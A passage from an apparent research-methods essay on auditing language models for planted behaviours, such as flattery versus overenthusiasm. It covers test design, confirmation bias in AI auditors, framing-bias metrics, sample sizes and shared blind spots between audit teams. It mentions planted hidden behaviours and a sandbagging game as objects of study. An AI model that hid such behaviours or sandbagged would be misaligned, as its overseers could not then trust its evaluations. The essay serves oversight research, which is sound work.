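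Suppose that the poem test fires 90% of the time for flattery and 10% of the time for enthusiasm, and that unclear results are rare enough to ignore. The auditor can estimate these rates from the flattering and gushing models. If the test fires:

P(flattery) = (0.54 × 0.9) / (0.54 × 0.9 + 0.46 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91

If it stays silent:

P(flattery) = (0.54 × 0.1) / (0.54 × 0.1 + 0.46 × 0.9) ≈ 0.12

A single test that distinguishes between the explanations can therefore raise or lower her estimate far more than her original probe did. Since the assistant in this example is only enthusiastic, the test will most likely come back negative.

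AI auditors may need a reminder to choose tests that could prove their guess wrong. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models play a game in which they see three numbers that follow a hidden rule, propose other triples and learn whether these fit. The models often preferred triples that agreed with their guess. Suppose the numbers are 2, 4, 6 and the rule is "any increasing numbers". A player who guesses "even numbers" and tries 8, 10, 12 gets a "yes", but that answer fits both the guess and the real rule. A "yes" to 1, 2, 50 would show that the guess is wrong.

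To counter confirmation bias, the researchers tried instructing models to propose a triple that is the opposite of the last one in some respect, or to keep track of both the rule and its complement. Together, the two instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. These averages match the results of the six models that reasoned before answering. For the five that answered directly, looking for opposites raised the rate from about 19% to 25%, but tracking two rules lowered it to 13%. An overseer should therefore check that an instruction helps the model doing the audit.

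### Pooling and reporting

After the tests, the auditor, a member of the second team and an outside reviewer each write down probabilities before they talk to one another:

| | Flattery | Enthusiasm | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| Second team | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Outside reviewer | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Average | 15% | 67% | 18% |

The overseer should decide beforehand which numbers lead to action, as Taylor and colleagues did with their 90% and 50% limits. Otherwise, an auditor who still suspects flattery could call 15% "a serious possibility", and one who doesn't could call it "unlikely".

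The final report includes the result under every framing, even those that turned out to be uninformative:

| Framing | Result | Flattery or enthusiasm? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's flattery probe | Higher after retraining | Hardly separates them |
| Open readouts | "Warm, excited tone" in most replies | Fits both |
| Oracle: "Is the assistant flattering the user?" | 85% "yes" | Hardly separates them |
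| Oracle: "Does the assistant praise users more than their work deserves?" | 20% "yes" | Favours enthusiasm |
| Poem by the user or a stranger | Almost equal praise | Strongly favours enthusiasm |

Readers should weigh each row by how well its test separates the explanations, rather than count the rows. Three of the five could be taken as evidence of flattery, and the auditor could easily add ten more like them by rewording the first oracle question. If two tests that separate the explanations well had disagreed, the auditor would have had to report that the answer depends on the framing.

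Bertran and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis also publish the exact prompts and the spread of results across reasonable alternatives. For the flattery audit, the prompts would include the overseer's original request.

### Two measures of framing bias

Researchers can measure whether the protocol works on planted-behaviour models, because they know the right answers. Let X be a behaviour that the auditor hears about in a tip, and Y the behaviour that the model really has. The tip is wrong if X and Y are different. Two measures correspond to the two errors from the first section:

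rise in false reports = P(reports X after a tip about X) − P(reports X without a tip)

fall in detection = P(reports Y without a tip) − P(reports Y after a tip about X)

Suppose the models are overly enthusiastic but don't flatter. Without a tip, 15% of auditors wrongly report flattery and 60% correctly report enthusiasm. After a tip about flattery, 45% report flattery and 40% report enthusiasm. With the tip, false reports are 30 percentage points higher and correct reports are 20 points lower.

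Researchers need to measure both false reports and detection, because an auditor's false reports can't rise if she never reports anything, and her detection can't fall if she always reports every behaviour she can think of. Each auditor should therefore name one main finding and give probabilities for any other candidates, instead of making ten guesses as in AuditBench. The main finding should also be specific. *Distill to Detect* counted "preference for owls" as a success, but not a vague statement that the model seemed biased.

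The researchers must also make sure that a "false" report is false, because a model trained to gush might have started to flatter as well. Sheshadri and colleagues measured each planted behaviour by running a model through 50 scenarios designed to bring it out and having another model score the replies. Researchers could run their flattery scenarios on the gushing models and drop any model that flatters more than it did before training.

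### An experiment

The experiment would combine three kinds of tip (right, wrong or none) with three sources of vocabulary:

- The auditor chooses her own concepts.
- A team that doesn't know the tip chooses them.
- The auditor first reads open readouts and takes her concepts from those.

AuditBench has suitable models, since its planted behaviours include both flattery and growing enthusiasm. Auditors of the flattering model can be given the wrong tip that it grows more enthusiastic, and vice versa. Auditors may report flattery more readily just because it is a well-known fault, so it is important to test both directions.

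Xiao and Yu's experiment on users' guesses is the closest precedent. A right guess generally improved accuracy, so an experiment without right tips would not measure the accuracy lost when a protocol makes auditors ignore good advice. A wrong guess misled only some of the models, so researchers should use several AI models as auditors, including some that are easily misled. Otherwise, there may be no bias for the protocol to reduce.

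The number of audits needed depends on the size of the effect. To tell a false-report rate of 45% from one of 15%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% significance level, each cell needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.45 − 0.15)² ≈ 33 audits

With 33 audits in each of the nine cells, the total is 297. This is a normal number per cell for this kind of research, since *Distill to Detect* used 30 audits per model and Bertran and colleagues kept about 30 valid runs per cell.

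33 audits per cell are only enough to show that a wrong tip has a large effect. Researchers need more audits to show that a different source of vocabulary reduces the effect, because they have to compare two differences.

| What researchers want to detect | Audits per cell |
|---|---|
| False reports rise from 15% to 45% | 33 |
| False reports rise from 15% to 30% | 118 |
| They rise by 30 points with one vocabulary and not at all with another | 55 |
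| They rise by 30 points with one vocabulary and by 10 with another | 136 |

The last row requires 1,224 audits in all. This is feasible with AI auditors, since Sheshadri and colleagues ran hundreds of audits for each tool. People would be far slower. In the first round of the sandbagging game, the blind team had 160 person-hours for five models, or 32 per model. At that rate, even 297 audits would take about 9,500 person-hours.

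These figures rest on the assumption that every audit is independent. If the researchers audit the same four gushing models repeatedly, they will learn a lot about those four but little about gushing models in general, so it is better to add models than to repeat audits.

Three controls would make the results easier to interpret. Auditors without a tip should receive an irrelevant note of the same length, so that the groups differ only in the note's content. Every auditor should have the same budget, because a procedure may find more simply because it involves more work. The scorer shouldn't know which tip the auditor received. If the scorer is an AI model, it should first pass a test against human judgments. Jo set a threshold of 95% agreement in advance, after rejecting an earlier scorer that had disagreed with people on 62.5% of new cases.

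The experiment tests only one part of the protocol, the source of the vocabulary. A fourth group of auditors could follow all eight steps with the same budget to show whether the whole protocol is worth the effort.

### Cost and false alarms

The protocol takes more work than an ordinary audit, and a second human team could double the hours. Not every model justifies the extra work, but writing down the framing takes only minutes, and an AI model can propose rival explanations almost for free. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a complete investigation by prompt edits at $1–2. An overseer with little money should start with these steps and pay for a second team only if a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

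John Horton and colleagues see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that preregistration is more important for such experiments, because researchers can easily keep trying variations until one gives the result they want.

Testing more concepts also produces more false alarms. If an auditor tests 200 concepts that haven't changed, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, she should expect ten. The usual correction divides 5% by 200, which gives a threshold of 0.025%. But to get a p-value that low, she would need at least 3,999 random networks.

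A more practical solution is to split the data. The auditor scans all 200 concepts on one half, picks the five most interesting, and tests only those five on the other half. Using a 1% threshold for each test keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work like the scan from its requirements because such work generates hypotheses and doesn't test them.

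### Known dangers

An overseer may already be worried about a specific danger, such as a model that helps people make weapons. She shouldn't have to wait for it to appear in an open readout, especially since a short readout can easily leave it out. Probes also tend to detect a known concept better than SAEs do.

The protocol allows targeted tests. If time is short, one person can run them immediately while another collects open readouts without seeing the test results. For a severe danger, the overseer should investigate every alarm, even those that look weaker when compared with decoys. In the fingerprint experiment, decoys protected innocent suspects, but they also reduced the share of guilty suspects that participants identified from about two thirds to under two fifths.

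### Blind spots that both teams share

A second team helps only if it notices things that the first one misses. Let q be the chance that a team fails to think of the right concept, and r the correlation between the two teams' failures:

P(both miss it) = q² + r × q × (1 − q)

If each team misses enthusiasm 40% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both miss it 16% of the time. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 28%. If they always fail on the same cases, both miss it 40% of the time, so the second team adds nothing.

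Two copies of the same AI model would probably be close to that last case. Even different models may share blind spots from their training data, as Bertran and colleagues warn about their AI analysts. Human colleagues who have read the same papers may do little better. The overseer can look for people from other fields, combine people with AI models from different companies, or use a list of concepts written for another purpose.

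The overseer can also measure how often the two teams miss the same behaviours. She can have both teams propose concepts for 50 models with planted behaviours, then count how many behaviours each team misses and how many both miss. Suppose each team misses the behaviour in 20 models. If their failures were independent, both would miss it in about 8 models, since 0.4 × 0.4 × 50 = 8. If both miss it in 18, the overseer needs a different second team. The count covers only behaviours that somebody thought of planting, so the true overlap could be higher.
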